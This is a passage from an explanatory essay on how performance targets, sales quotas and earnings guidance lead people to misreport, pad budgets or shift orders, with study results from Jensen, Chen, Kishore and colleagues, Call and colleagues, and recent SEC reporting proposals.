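| Overruled a correct check at least once to claim more | 25% | 46% | 26% |

The target group made more false claims but didn't produce significantly more words. Participants were also more likely to cheat the closer they were to nine words, which is consistent with a small lie causing less guilt than a large one. These results support Jensen's claim that targets tempt more people to lie.

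Under the piece rate, one student invented 38 words, almost half of that group's false claims. Someone lying to meet a target has little reason to claim much more than the target. A company that switches from targets to straight-line pay may therefore have fewer liars, but it needs to check its most impressive results more carefully. Cadsby and colleagues suggest random checks on people who claim to have met a target, and closer checks on large claims under a piece rate.

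The study tested each scheme in a single session, so anything unusual about that session could have affected the result. About a quarter of the target group's deliberate false claims earned them no money, and without these, the difference in false words was only borderline statistically significant. Honest participants also earned far less under the target, because nine words was hard to reach. Low pay can't fully explain the cheating, since the tournament was about as hard to win and produced little of it. But a student who cheated in the tournament took the prize from another student rather than from the researchers, which may have discouraged cheating.

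The experiment tested only misreporting. The researchers set the target, so participants could not pad it, and a one-minute word game gave them little opportunity to move results between periods. The experiment therefore supports one part of Jensen's case but does not test budget negotiation.

### What a company could lose without targets

If targets make people work harder, a company may be willing to put up with some gaming. Jensen quotes the psychologist Edwin Locke's summary of more than 500 studies, about 90 percent of which found that goals improved performance. In one survey of real organisations, the average gain was 16 percent. Jensen replies that such studies rarely measure the harm from gaming, especially harm that takes years to appear. The company should keep its targets only if the extra output outweighs the bad planning and manipulation that come with them. He guesses that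 it usually doesn't, but says there are no good statistics.

He also points to an experiment by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma in which participants had the chance to lie about falling just short of a goal. They lied 48 percent of the time when they were paid for reaching the goal, 34.8 percent when they had the goal but no payment for it, and 14.8 percent when the researchers had only asked them to do their best. Because most of the increase came from the goal alone, a company that adopts straight-line pay but keeps setting ambitious goals should expect some of the lying to continue.

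Stevens notes that slack can also help a company absorb shocks, and that superiors may allow it in order to encourage coordination and new ideas. Top managers interviewed in the 1970s had at least a rough idea of how much slack their subordinates were hiding. A superior who knowingly allows slack is doing the subordinate a favor, and might get one in return.

Schatzberg and Stevens (2008), in *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization*, ran an experiment with 96 MBA students in pairs. In each pair, a producer proposed a budget and chose high or low effort. The manager could see the budget but not the effort. The producer earned the most with a budget of zero and low effort. When managers could reject a budget, slack fell by about half. But managers who allowed more slack expected more effort from their producers and on average got it, especially when the pairs stayed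 together. This raised managers' expected pay without lowering producers'.

The producers chose their effort before they knew whether the manager would accept the budget, so any gratitude must have been for the manager's earlier decisions or for ones they hoped for. This helps to explain why lasting pairs did better. The students had also played both roles many times and knew what a producer could make, so the slack was obvious. In Jensen's company, the senior executives didn't know enough about the divisions' markets to tell a generous budget from a demanding one, so they could hardly use slack as a gift.

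A budget bonus can also serve as insurance. Under straight-line pay, a manager's income rises and falls with luck. Schatzberg and Stevens cite a 1978 analysis by Demski and Feltham, who compared a piece rate with a contract that pays a basic wage plus a bonus for reaching the budget. The budget contract can be better for both sides when the worker dislikes risk and the employer can't easily observe effort, because the wage is safe and the bonus still gives a reason to work. Jensen accepts part of this. He says the more managers dislike risk, the flatter the pay line has to be, which also gives them less reason to work.

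The case for straight-line pay is strongest where managers can easily shift their results and other departments depend on their forecasts. It is weaker where luck strongly affects results and the employer can see the slack anyway.

### Companies that gave up budgets

Some companies have gone further than Jensen recommends and dropped the budget altogether. The best known is Svenska Handelsbanken, Sweden's largest bank when he was writing, which abandoned budgets in 1970. He also lists Volvo, IKEA, Ericsson and about ten others, most of them Scandinavian, that had done the same or were doing so.

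The list shows that a large company can survive for decades without a budget, but it doesn't test Jensen's remedy, which is to keep the budget for planning and stop basing pay on it. A company could abolish its budget and still pay bonuses for hitting another target, and its managers would have the same reason to negotiate an easy target. To judge the remedy, we would need to know how these companies paid their managers before and after abolishing their budgets, and whether their forecasts improved.

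Jensen gives no such figures. He relies largely on articles by Hope and Fraser, who also wrote a white paper for the Beyond Budgeting Round Table, a group set up to study companies without budgets. Companies that succeed without budgets are more likely to be studied than companies that drop them and later bring them back. Even a careful comparison of profits would be hard to interpret, because a bank that trusts its managers enough to do without budgets probably differs from its competitors in other ways. Jensen also believes that relying less on budget targets helps to explain the higher productivity of start-ups and of companies bought out with borrowed money. But managers in such firms often own a large part of the business, which gives them a strong reason to work hard regardless of budget targets.

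## Sales forecasts and sales bonuses

A manufacturer that sells from stock has to decide how much to make before its customers order. Its salespeople usually know best what those customers will want, so the company asks them for forecasts.

Suppose a part costs $50 to make. A leftover part sells for $10, so the company loses $40 on each one. If stock runs out, an emergency production run costs $100 a part, or $50 more than usual. Customers will order 200 parts in a weak market and 300 in a strong one, and the company thinks both are equally likely. Without a forecast, it does best to make 300, which leaves it with 100 unwanted parts half the time and costs it $2,000 on average. An honest salesperson who knows the market could save it that money. But if the salesperson forecasts 200 in a strong market and the company believes it, the emergency run costs an extra $5,000, which the company would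 have avoided by making 300 parts without asking for a forecast.

### Why sales forecasts can be too low or too high

Chen (2005), in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, explains why salespeople might forecast less than they expect to sell. Companies want to reward effort, but sales are a poor measure of it, because a hard worker in a poor territory can sell less than an idle one in a rich territory. It makes sense, then, to set a quota for each territory and pay salespeople according to how much of it they achieve. But only the salesperson really knows what the territory can yield, and basing the quota on their forecast gives them a reason to forecast low, a practice known as sandbagging.

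Companies use quotas anyway. *Bonuses Versus Commissions* (Kishore, Rao and colleagues, 2013) cites a 1998 survey of Fortune 500 companies in which 95 percent had sales pay plans with a quota.

Forecasts can also be too high. Scheele writes in *Using the right incentives to improve forecast accuracy* that this is often a systematic problem with demand forecasts, and that incentives can be one reason. A salesperson on a plain commission loses money when stock runs out but pays nothing for leftover parts, so they have reason to forecast 300 every time. Soviet plants had the same reason to exaggerate when their declarations affected how much steel they received.

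The direction of the bias therefore depends partly on how the company uses the forecast. If it uses one figure to set both the quota and the stock, the salesperson has a reason to forecast low and a reason to forecast high, and the company can't assume that the two reasons cancel out.

### Gonik's scheme at IBM Brazil

In a 1978 *Harvard Business Review* article, J. Gonik described a bonus scheme he had introduced in IBM's Brazilian sales operations. Chen reports that Gonik thought managers wanted to pay salespeople for how much they sold, to pay them for effort even in tough areas, and to get fresh information about the market.

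The scheme expresses both the salesperson's forecast and the actual sales as percentages of the company's objective for the territory. Chen's bonus formula is the 1971 Soviet formula with different letters for the variables, so honest forecasting earns a larger bonus for the same reason.

A company can print the formula's results as a grid so that salespeople don't have to do any algebra. The grid below illustrates Chen's version of the formula and does not use Gonik's figures. It leaves out any base payment and assumes that each percentage point forecast earns $10, each point sold beyond the forecast adds $5, and each point short of it subtracts $15.

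| Actual sales, as a share of the objective | Forecast 50% | Forecast 100% | Forecast 150% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 | $250 | $0 |
| 100% | $750 | $1,000 | $750 |
| 150% | $1,000 | $1,250 | $1,500 |

In each row, the bonus is highest where the forecast equals the sales. In each column, it rises with sales.

Dividing by the objective lets someone in a difficult territory earn as much as someone in an easy one, but it also gives salespeople a reason to argue for a lower objective. A salesperson who forecasts 300 parts and sells 300 earns a bonus of $1,000 if the objective was 300, but $1,500 if it was 200. Forecasting low would not raise the bonus. If the company bases next year's objective on this year's sales, the ratchet effect returns, because selling more this year raises next year's objective.

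Bill Holbird, a sales manager at Sony, thought the company had set its objectives badly. Selling Power's *The Force Is with You* (2010) quotes him as saying that the person in charge of quotas could double the goal of anyone he disliked. Sony then let its salespeople help set their targets and began paying them from the first dollar of sales, whereas the old plan had paid nothing below 90 percent of the goal. Holbird thought the new plan was working much better and that the sales force could supply a much more accurate forecast. This is one manager's opinion, and because Sony made both changes together, it is hard to tell which one helped.

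The evidence for Gonik's own scheme is not much better. Gonik said that it had worked in Brazil, but he had designed it himself, and Chen repeats his claim without any figures.

### Chen's menu of contracts

Chen tested the scheme in a theoretical model with one company, one salesperson and one product. Sales are the sum of market conditions, the salesperson's effort and luck. Only the salesperson knows whether the market is strong or weak, and the company has to choose how much to make before the orders come in.

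Chen compared Gonik's scheme with a *menu* of two contracts, each paying a fixed amount plus a constant commission. The salesperson's choice between them reveals the market. In one of his examples, the market brings 3 units when it is strong and 2 when it is weak, and each unit sold is worth 1 to the company before it pays the salesperson. With a moderate amount of luck and a moderate dislike of risk, his formulas give this menu:

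- *Fixed pay*: the basic wage, whatever the sales.
- *Commission*: the basic wage, plus 0.8 for each unit sold above 3.3 and minus 0.8 for each unit below.

In a strong market, a salesperson who takes the commission contract adds 0.8 units through effort and expects to sell 3.8 in total. The bonus averages 0.4, which is just enough to make up for the effort and the risk. In a weak market, the same effort would bring sales of only 2.8 and an average loss of 0.4, so the salesperson takes the fixed pay. The company can tell from this choice whether the market is strong or weak, so it knows how much to make.

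Gonik's scheme also reveals whether the market is strong or weak. In Chen's model the salesperson's forecast may differ from what they expect to sell, but by the same amount in both markets, so a company that knows how much the salesperson dislikes risk can correct for it. Weitzman thought a planner might not know this. The disadvantage is that the salesperson works equally hard in both markets. In a strong market they also collect a bonus on sales that would have come anyway. The company can't recover that money by cutting the base payment, because the job would then not be worth taking in a weak market.

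In Chen's 81 numerical examples, the company's expected profit was on average 4.27 percent lower under Gonik's scheme than under the menu. A single commission contract for both markets yielded 3.97 percent less than Gonik's scheme. The menu yielded 8.82 percent less than the company could earn if it could see both the market and the salesperson's effort. Chen warns that these percentages depend on the operating costs he assumed, and that other costs could make them as large or as small as one likes.

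Although the menu does better on average, Chen's formula gives the salesperson in a weak market no commission in any of the 81 examples, so that person makes no selling effort. This raises the company's profit because it no longer has to overpay in strong markets. But Gonik wanted to reward people who work hard in tough areas, and these menus give them no extra pay for doing so. The formula would leave some commission in the weak market if strong markets were rarer or the two markets were more alike.

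Chen doesn't treat the result as final, because Gonik's scheme is simpler to run. A company with ten territories and two possible markets in each would need 40 numbers for its menus, whereas Gonik's scheme needs one objective per territory and one shared formula.

The model also leaves out the temptation to forecast high. Chen assumes that an emergency production run covers any shortfall in stock, so the salesperson never loses a sale to a shortage. Where companies do run out, a salesperson might well inflate the forecast under either scheme to make sure there is enough stock.

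### Salespeople who forecast with different skill

In Chen's model, the company knows how far luck can throw a forecast off, and the possible error is the same for every salesperson. In practice, some salespeople know their customers better than others, and the company would like to know whose forecasts to rely on. If one salesperson expects to sell 250 parts, give or take 10, and another expects to sell 250, give or take 100, the company needs much less spare stock for the first.

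The draft paper *Compensation Schemes for Salespersons Who Forecast Demand* extends Chen's work to this case. Salespeople state a probability for every possible level of demand, and the paper ranks their skill by how *refined* these forecasts are. Suppose a customer orders 200 parts half the time and 300 the other half. An unskilled salesperson always gives each quantity a 50 percent chance. A skilled one gives one quantity an 80 percent chance and is right four times out of five. Both are honest, and both state probabilities that match the long-run results. The skilled forecasts are more refined because they average out to the unskilled forecast.

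The paper's main theorem concerns salespeople who each forecast at a fixed level of refinement. If these levels differ, the company can design contracts that lead each salesperson to reveal their level and make whatever effort the company wants. Those with more refined forecasts earn more on average.

Under these contracts, pay may fall as sales rise. To identify a precise forecaster, a contract can pay well for sales near the forecast and badly for sales far above or below it. A salesperson who is about to overshoot would then rather lose or delay an order. The model avoids this by assuming that salespeople can't see their sales until they have finished working, and the paper acknowledges that if they can see some sales earlier, the best contract may be one where pay never falls as sales rise. Most salespeople can count their orders as they come in. If they differ only in forecasting skill,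 the company can get honest answers with pay that always rises with sales.

### From bonus to commission at a drug company

In models, salespeople calculate their best response to a pay plan. Kishore and colleagues studied what happened when a real company changed its plan. They persuaded a large, unnamed drug company in an emerging market to replace its quota bonus with a commission in October 2008, then compared the 18 months before the change with the 18 months after it in 458 sales territories.

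Under the old plan, salespeople received a salary and a quarterly bonus if their territory reached its quota. The bonus was about 2.5 percent of the quota. Under the new one, they earned a commission of 8.33 percent, or one-twelfth, on sales above a lower quota, which the company initially set at 70 percent of what the old one would have been. The researchers chose the terms so that a territory that exactly met the old quota would earn the same under both plans. For a territory with an old quota of $100,000, the payments would be:

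| Quarterly sales | Old bonus | New commission |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $90,000 | 0 | $1,667 |
| $100,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| $120,000 | $2,500 | $4,167 |

The new plan should motivate people who had no hope of reaching the old quota and people who could easily beat it, but it might do nothing for those in between. The researchers built a simple model in which sales equal ability times effort. With the numbers used for one of their graphs, a weak salesperson makes no extra effort under the bonus and sells 20 units under the commission. An average one sells 50 under the bonus and 48 under the commission. A strong one stops at 50 under the bonus but sells 108 under the commission.

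The researchers' preferred estimate is that sales per person rose by about 24 percent. The least productive territories gained most, with an estimated rise of 41.5 percent at the 10th percentile of productivity, compared with 15.1 percent at the 75th and 20.0 percent at the 90th. The model predicts roughly this pattern, which makes sense given how hard the old quotas were. Only 14 percent of salespeople had been meeting them, whereas 60 percent met the new, lower ones.

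The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. Average sales per person rose by 10 percent before any adjustment. The researchers then adjusted for quotas, staff turnover and changes in the market in six different ways, and got estimates from 22 to 58 percent. Every territory switched in the same month, so there was no group still on the old plan to compare with. The researchers avoided having one because they worried that salespeople would behave differently if they knew they were part of a comparison.

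This went only part of the way towards Jensen's straight-line pay, because the commission still started at a quota set by the company. Management tried to avoid the ratchet effect by leaving the latest quarter's sales out of the formula for the next quota, and the researchers found no sign that quotas followed recent sales upwards.

### Moving orders across the end of the quarter

Like Chrysler's dealers, salespeople with a quarterly quota can gain by delaying orders or bringing them forward, as the economist Paul Oyer explained in a 1998 article on fiscal year-ends. Production planners call the resulting surge in sales at the end of a period the "hockey stick".

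A surge alone doesn't prove that salespeople moved orders, because they may have worked harder as the deadline approached. Kishore and colleagues therefore also looked at the following month. Sales should drop once the new quarter begins if salespeople have pulled orders forward, and jump if they have held orders back.

The researchers grouped territories by how much of the quarter's quota they had sold after two months. The table shows their estimates converted to percentages. Each figure compares the last month of the quarter, or the month after it, with an ordinary month in the middle of a quarter.

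| Share of quota sold after two months | Bonus: last month | Bonus: month after | Commission: last month | Commission: month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | −34% | +36% | +32% | +5% (borderline) |
| Two-thirds to 100% | +16% | no clear change | +10% | no clear change |
| One-third to two-thirds | +5% | −11% | +5% | no clear change |
| Less than one-third | −27% | +18% | −17% (borderline) | no clear change |

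Under the bonus, territories that had already reached their quota sold a third less than usual in the last month of the quarter and a third more than usual in the next month. Territories with almost no chance of reaching it showed a similar pattern. Those that were short of it but could still reach it sold a little more at the end of the quarter and less afterwards. Under the commission, territories above the quota kept selling hard, and there was little sign that anybody had moved orders between months.

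Territories reached the quota within two months in only roughly 6 percent of quarter-ends over the whole study. Some of them may also have slowed down for an innocent reason, such as pharmacies having already filled their shelves. The commission figures are evidence against this explanation, since full shelves should have caused a dip there too. But the commission quotas were lower, so territories that reached them early had not necessarily sold as much.

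How easily salespeople can move orders also depends on what the company sells. Steenburgh found no sign of it in a 2008 study of office equipment sales. Kishore and colleagues suggest that a deal for expensive equipment involves long negotiations, bank credit and managers on both sides, so a salesperson can't easily change its date. Drug orders were small and frequent, and salespeople could offer a pharmacy longer credit or other favourable terms to order at a time that suited the salesperson.

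Steadier orders can help a production planner as much as a better forecast. In *Sales-Force Incentives and Inventory Management*, Chen (2000) argues that companies should choose sales pay partly to make orders steadier, and proposes a pay package that encourages salespeople to spread their effort over time. The drug company got steadier orders without asking its salespeople for forecasts.

### The visits that brought no commission

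The commission had a drawback that doesn't appear in the sales figures. The company's salespeople visited pharmacies, which placed orders, and doctors, who prescribed the drugs. Pharmacists could legally substitute another company's version of a drug, so a visit to a doctor rarely led to an immediate sale. The company still valued these visits, because over the years they made doctors and their patients more likely to insist on its brand.

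After the change, visits to doctors fell from 10.08 to 7.93 a day, while visits to pharmacies rose from 4.92 to 6.74. The difference was greatest among salespeople who had reached their quota. Under the bonus, they had nothing more to gain from selling that quarter, so they increased their daily visits to doctors from 8.02 to 12.98. Under the commission, they still earned money on each further sale, and their visits to doctors fell from 8.50 to 6.86.

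Kishore and colleagues suggest that companies may keep lump-sum bonuses because a salesperson who stops selling at the quota has time for work that the company can't easily measure. This only helps if the company has such work and the salesperson does it instead of going home.

Salespeople reported their own visits, and the company checked them only at random. Someone who had met the quota could have overstated their visits by more. If visits did fall as reported, the loss of goodwill among doctors might take longer than 18 months to reduce sales. In that case, the productivity gain would overstate the company's benefit from the change.

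### Giving the forecast to somebody neutral

A company can also separate forecasting from selling by giving the final forecast to people who earn nothing from sales, much as some governments separate out their economic forecasting. These forecasters would still depend on the sales force for information, but if a salesperson's forecasts have always been 20 percent too low, they can adjust for it. The salesperson may notice and forecast even lower, so the correction works best when the company doesn't use the final figure to set the quota or ration stock, because the salesperson then has little reason to care what it is.

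Even a neutral forecaster has to allow for salespeople who shift orders from one period to another. At the drug company, a forecast based only on what doctors and pharmacies wanted would have been badly wrong for a territory that had met its quota early. But this kind of gaming is partly predictable because it depends on the pay plan. A forecaster who knew how far each territory was from its quota could have expected the weak last month of the quota period and the strong month after it, without asking the salespeople.

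## Companies that forecast their own earnings

Securities analysts at banks and brokers predict the profits of listed companies, whose shares trade on a stock exchange. The analysts depend on each company's executives for much of their information. Many executives also publish their own forecast, known as *earnings guidance*, which typically states the profit per share they expect in the coming quarter or year.

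Executives who forecast their company's earnings also control its spending and make many of the estimates in its accounts, so they can do a lot to bring the result to the forecast. Investors compare the announced earnings with the forecast and buy or sell shares in response. This is probably the closest that ordinary working life comes to paying people for accurate forecasts, except that investors punish results below the forecast but not above it.

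The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, used to bar companies from including earnings forecasts in their filings. The SEC doubted that market forces alone would make managers forecast truthfully, according to *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Stocken, 2014).

### What a miss costs

*The Walkdown to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2001) reviews research on how investors react to earnings. Share prices fall more when companies miss analysts' forecasts than they rise when companies beat them by the same amount, especially if the companies are growing fast. Investors mostly look at the latest forecasts and seem not to care how analysts arrived at them.

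Suppose that in January analysts expect a company to earn $1.10 a share, while its executives expect $1.00. By December, the executives have persuaded the analysts to lower their forecast to $0.98. If the company then earns $1.00, it beats the forecast by 2 cents, although it has earned 10 cents less than analysts expected in January.

Some companies avoid guidance for this reason. Call, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management*, quote the finance chief of the clothing company Hanesbrands, who didn't want to worry every quarter about being "a penny long or a penny short".

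### Talking forecasts down

In 1998 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, complained of a "game of winks and nods" in which companies steered analysts towards forecasts the companies could beat. Richardson and colleagues looked for signs of this in 681,413 forecasts of annual earnings that individual analysts made between 1983 and 1998. For each company, they took the median forecast in each of the 12 months before it announced its earnings, and compared those medians with what the company earned.

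A year ahead, the share of companies for which the analysts' forecasts were too high was 19 percentage points larger than the share for which they were too low. In the last month, the share with forecasts that were too low was 11 points larger. Analysts learn more as the year goes on, which should make their forecasts more accurate but doesn't explain why they ended up too low more often than too high.

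This switch appeared only from 1992 onwards, and by 1995–98 the balance in the last month had reached 22 points. The forecast errors were small, but a difference of one or two cents is enough to turn a missed forecast into a beaten one. For a share worth $30, the median forecast a year ahead was about 8 cents too high over the whole period, while the median last-month forecast in 1995–98 was 1.5 cents too low.

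Richardson and colleagues think executives had more to gain in the 1990s because they owned more stock options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. Between 1980 and 1994, the average value of chief executives' options grew by 683 percent, compared with 97 percent for salary and bonus. In May 1991, the SEC effectively ended a rule that made executives hold shares bought with options for six months before selling. Many companies banned insiders from trading in the two months or so before an earnings announcement. These bans, meant to prevent insider trading, pushed executives' sales into the weeks just after the announcement, when beating a forecast was worth most.

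The switch to low forecasts was strongest in companies that issued new shares after the announcement, or whose insiders were selling. It also appeared in a fixed set of companies that existed from 1986 to 1998, so newly listed companies can't have caused it. This is good evidence about motive, but the researchers saw only the forecasts, not the conversations behind them. Analysts also had reason to please executives, because their banks wanted to handle the companies' share issues. In a 2002 study of quarterly earnings, Matsumoto also concluded that managers guided analysts' forecasts down to avoid disappointing investors.

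Since late 2000, the SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure has prohibited companies from giving such information only to selected people, so an executive who wants to lower expectations now has to do it in public.

### Adjusting the accounts

An executive whose company is about to miss its forecast can also raise reported profit by adjusting the accounts. Companies record most sales when they deliver the goods, not when customers pay, so profit differs from cash received. Accountants call the difference *accruals*, and much of it depends on judgement.

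Suppose a company with 10 million shares has forecast earnings of $1.00 a share but is heading for $0.98, so it is $200,000 short. Customers owe it $20 million, and it normally assumes that 5 percent of this will never be paid, which reduces profit by $1 million. If the executives assume 4 percent instead, the deduction falls to $800,000 and the company meets its forecast, ignoring tax. The executives have not invented any sales, and an auditor may find it hard to prove that 4 percent is wrong.

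Kasznik (1999) studied companies that published forecasts of their annual earnings. Where earnings were falling short of the forecast, he found unusually high accruals, as we would expect if managers were raising reported profit towards their own forecast. The adjustments were larger where shareholders were more likely to sue over a missed forecast. Managers who had forecast too low showed no sign of pushing their earnings down, and were twice as likely as the others to revise the forecast instead.

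This is the most direct evidence that executives steer reported earnings towards their own forecasts, but high accruals can have innocent causes. When business is disappointing, customers pay late and unsold goods pile up, and both raise accruals. Honest optimism could also produce the pattern. Call and colleagues cite Gong, Li and Xie, who think the same errors of judgement affect managers' forecasts and their accounts. A manager who overestimates sales may also overestimate how many customers will pay. The link with lawsuits is harder to explain in this way.

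### Cutting useful spending

Executives can also raise this year's profit by spending less or by changing how the company operates. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. Of those surveyed, 78 percent would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth. According to *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, 55 percent would delay starting a project to avoid missing an earnings target, even at a cost to the company. Executives also reported putting off maintenance and hiring.

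Graham and colleagues found that executives preferred to meet an earnings target through steps such as delaying a project, rather than by adjusting the accounts within the rules. That is worrying, because a generous estimate of bad debts costs a company little, while a delayed project can cost it a lot. But the survey came soon after several accounting scandals, when executives may have been readier to admit to delaying a project than to adjusting the accounts. Their answers also don't show how often they took such steps or how much value was lost. And the earnings target could be the analysts' figure or last year's profit rather than the company's own forecast.

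In *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, Roychowdhury found some evidence in company accounts that companies manipulate their operations to meet analysts' annual forecasts. One sign was unusually high production costs, because a manufacturer can raise its profit by making goods it doesn't need. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million and sells 100,000 units. If it makes 100,000, each unit carries $10 of the fixed costs. If it makes 125,000, each carries $8, and the $200,000 carried by the 25,000 unsold units is recorded as inventory instead of being deducted from this year's profit. This year's profit is $200,000 higher, but the company has spent money on goods that nobody has ordered.

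### Telling steering from good foresight

A company that often lands on its forecast may be steering its results, or its executives may know the business well. To tell these apart, researchers look at how results are spread around the forecast. The table shows how the results of 100 companies might compare with their forecasts in three imaginary cases.

| Result | Poor forecasts, no steering | Good forecasts, no steering | Poor forecasts, with steering |
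|---|---|---|---|
| Misses by more than 2 cents | 35 | 15 | 35 |
| Misses by 1 or 2 cents | 12 | 25 | 2 |
| Meets the forecast exactly | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| Beats it by 1 or 2 cents | 12 | 25 | 14 |
| Beats it by more than 2 cents | 35 | 15 | 35 |

Good foresight produces more near misses as well as more narrow beats. Steering turns would-be narrow misses into hits or beats, which leaves fewer results just below the forecast. Call and colleagues found that companies that gave quarterly guidance had more narrow beats, more exact hits and more misses of 2 cents or less than similar companies that didn't. They conclude that guidance helps analysts forecast accurately. Some of these companies may have been steering too, but steering alone would not have produced the extra near misses.

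The gap is a useful sign of gaming only because investors punish companies mainly for falling short of their forecasts. Workers paid for accuracy itself would also hold good results down to the forecast. Results would cluster around the forecast from both sides, much as they do when workers forecast well.

Even a clear gap just below the forecast doesn't show how companies met it, because executives can also beat a forecast narrowly by talking it down, without changing the result. Researchers have found a similar gap around zero, with surprisingly few companies reporting a small loss and many reporting a small profit. Unusually high accruals can be a sign that a company has adjusted its accounts to avoid a loss, but Dechow, Richardson and Tuna found them in companies with small losses as well as small profits, so accounting adjustments could not explain the gap.

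A second check is whether the extra profit disappears later. If the company in the bad-debt example was wrong to assume 4 percent, it will have to record the other $200,000 as a loss when customers fail to pay. Kishore and colleagues used the same reasoning when they looked for a drop in drug sales in the month after a quota deadline. Honest mistakes also reverse, so a reversal at a single company proves little. Reversals are stronger evidence of gaming if they are especially common after results that only just met the forecast. Cuts in spending are harder to catch, because a cancelled research project may not reduce profit for years.

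### Companies that give guidance every quarter

Call and colleagues found fewer signs of manipulated accounts at companies that gave earnings guidance than at companies that didn't, the opposite of what we would expect if guidance makes executives manipulate their accounts. They took 16,888 cases between 2001 and early 2011 in which a company issued a forecast of its quarterly earnings in the 90 days before the quarter ended. They matched each with a company that gave no guidance that quarter but was similar in traits such as size, profitability and how predictable its earnings were. Then they estimated what each company's accruals should have been, given its industry, sales growth, equipment and cash flow, and treated any difference from that estimate, positive or negative, as a sign of manipulation.

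| Guidance | Average unexplained accruals, as a share of assets |
|---|---|
| None this quarter (matched companies) | 2.64% |
| In 1 of the last 4 quarters | 2.93% |
| In 2 of the last 4 | 2.81% |
| In 3 of the last 4 | 2.53% |
| In all 4 | 2.35% |

Companies that gave guidance had 4.3 percent less in unexplained accruals on average, and those that gave it every quarter had 10.9 percent less. For a company with assets of $1 billion, the average difference is only about $1.1 million a quarter. A second measure, based on revenue that companies had not yet collected, gave similar results.

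Companies that gave guidance in only one quarter out of four had more unexplained accruals than those that gave none. This comparison is rough because the researchers matched companies across the whole sample, not within each row. Still, the benefit seems to come from regular guidance, and companies that give it occasionally may be choosing the quarters that suit them.

Companies decide for themselves whether to give guidance, so the difference may come from the kind of company that does. A business with steady orders can forecast easily and has little need to adjust its accounts. Matching accounts for this only as far as the researchers could measure it, so they also followed companies that started or stopped giving guidance. Unexplained accruals fell from 2.97 to 2.30 percent of assets in the 57 companies that started, and rose from 2.31 to 2.65 percent in the 110 that stopped. This rules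 out fixed differences between companies as the explanation, but a company may well start giving guidance because its business has become easier to predict, and stop when it becomes harder. The revenue measure did not change in either group.

Kasznik's result has its own selection problem. He studied companies that had volunteered a forecast and were then falling short of it. Companies whose executives foresaw a difficult year may not have published a forecast.

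The two studies don't really contradict each other. Kasznik looked at annual forecasts that were going wrong, while Call and colleagues averaged over good and bad quarters. Executives in the second study also made their forecasts when part of the quarter was already over, so they could hit them without adjusting the accounts much. Call and colleagues suggest that executives who can use guidance to change what the market expects have less need to change the accounts. If so, the accounts may look honest partly because the forecasts were low.

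The evidence on spending is mixed. Cheng, Subramanyam and Zhang found in 2008 that companies that often issued earnings guidance invested significantly less in research and development than those that issued it occasionally. Call and colleagues found less manipulation of spending and production among companies that gave guidance, although this was a side test in a study of accounts.

### Stopping guidance or giving a range

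In 2006 the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment workers, joined a business ethics institute in urging companies to stop giving quarterly guidance. Coca-Cola, McDonald's and AT&T were among those that stopped. In surveys by an association of investor relations staff, the share of companies giving quarterly guidance fell from 75 percent in 2003 to 27 percent in 2007.

Besides the rise in unexplained accruals, Call and colleagues cite two studies in which companies that stopped issuing guidance became less open with investors. Some of these companies may have both stopped guiding and become less open because they were in trouble. A third study found that after guidance stopped, the gap between what insiders and outsiders knew narrowed more at companies that had guided regularly than at those that had guided less often. Analysts keep publishing forecasts after executives stop, so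 executives still have a figure to beat, and it is less accurate than before.

A company can instead publish a range, such as $0.95 to $1.05 a share. A range reflects uncertainty better than a single number, and an executive heading for $0.98 no longer has to find 2 cents to meet a forecast of $1.00. But if investors treat the middle of the range as the real forecast, $0.98 is still a miss. Executives can also set the whole range too low. Ranges are also less precise, and Choi and colleagues found in 2011 that frequent and precise guidance helped investors to anticipate future earnings.

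### What auditors can check

An audit makes it harder for a company to fake the result that investors will compare with its forecast. That should make the forecast more believable, though the audit doesn't make it honest. *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure* examines companies in 30 countries outside the United States. Those that paid for more thorough audits published forecasts more often, and their share prices reacted more strongly to those forecasts. The audits may not be the cause, because companies with nothing to hide may be more willing both to pay for a good auditor and to publish forecasts.

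Auditors can challenge a company's estimate of bad debts, but executives are entitled to delay a project or talk down the company's prospects. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, companies relied less on accounting adjustments to meet analysts' forecasts and more on talking down expectations. Fewer companies beat the forecasts by a cent or less.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring fewer American companies to have their auditors vouch for their internal financial controls. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) reports the SEC's estimate that about 81 percent of companies would fall below the proposed size threshold.

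### Reporting twice a year

The SEC is also considering letting companies report their results less often. It has required half-yearly reports since 1955 and quarterly reports since 1970. On 5 May 2026, it proposed letting companies choose half-yearly reports instead (Adams, Lesmes and Medvinsky, 2026, *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Framework*). Supporters argue that quarterly reports cost too much and make executives think too much about the next three months.

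The SEC had received about 37,000 comments, many of them form letters, shortly before the July deadline, according to The Daily Upside's *SEC Is Revamping Earnings Season. Will Companies Really Ditch Quarterly Reports?* It was still reviewing them in August. The plan remained a proposal in late 2026, and A&O Shearman expected final rules in early 2027.

The proposal concerns reports of past results, not forecasts. *SEC Unveils Plan to Let Companies Move to Semiannual Reports* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) notes that companies could still publish earnings and outlooks every three months. The CFA Institute campaigned against quarterly guidance but now opposes half-yearly reports, warning that they would leave investors less well informed (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*).

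Britain dropped its quarterly reporting requirement in 2014. Many British companies still report every quarter because their investors want them to, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026), and studies have found no major differences in financial performance among those that switched. American companies may behave similarly. Those in the S&P 500 share index have a further reason to be careful because the index has its own rules on quarterly reporting, as McGee, Gillison and Sen note in *SEC proposes allowing public companies to opt out of quarterly earnings reports*.

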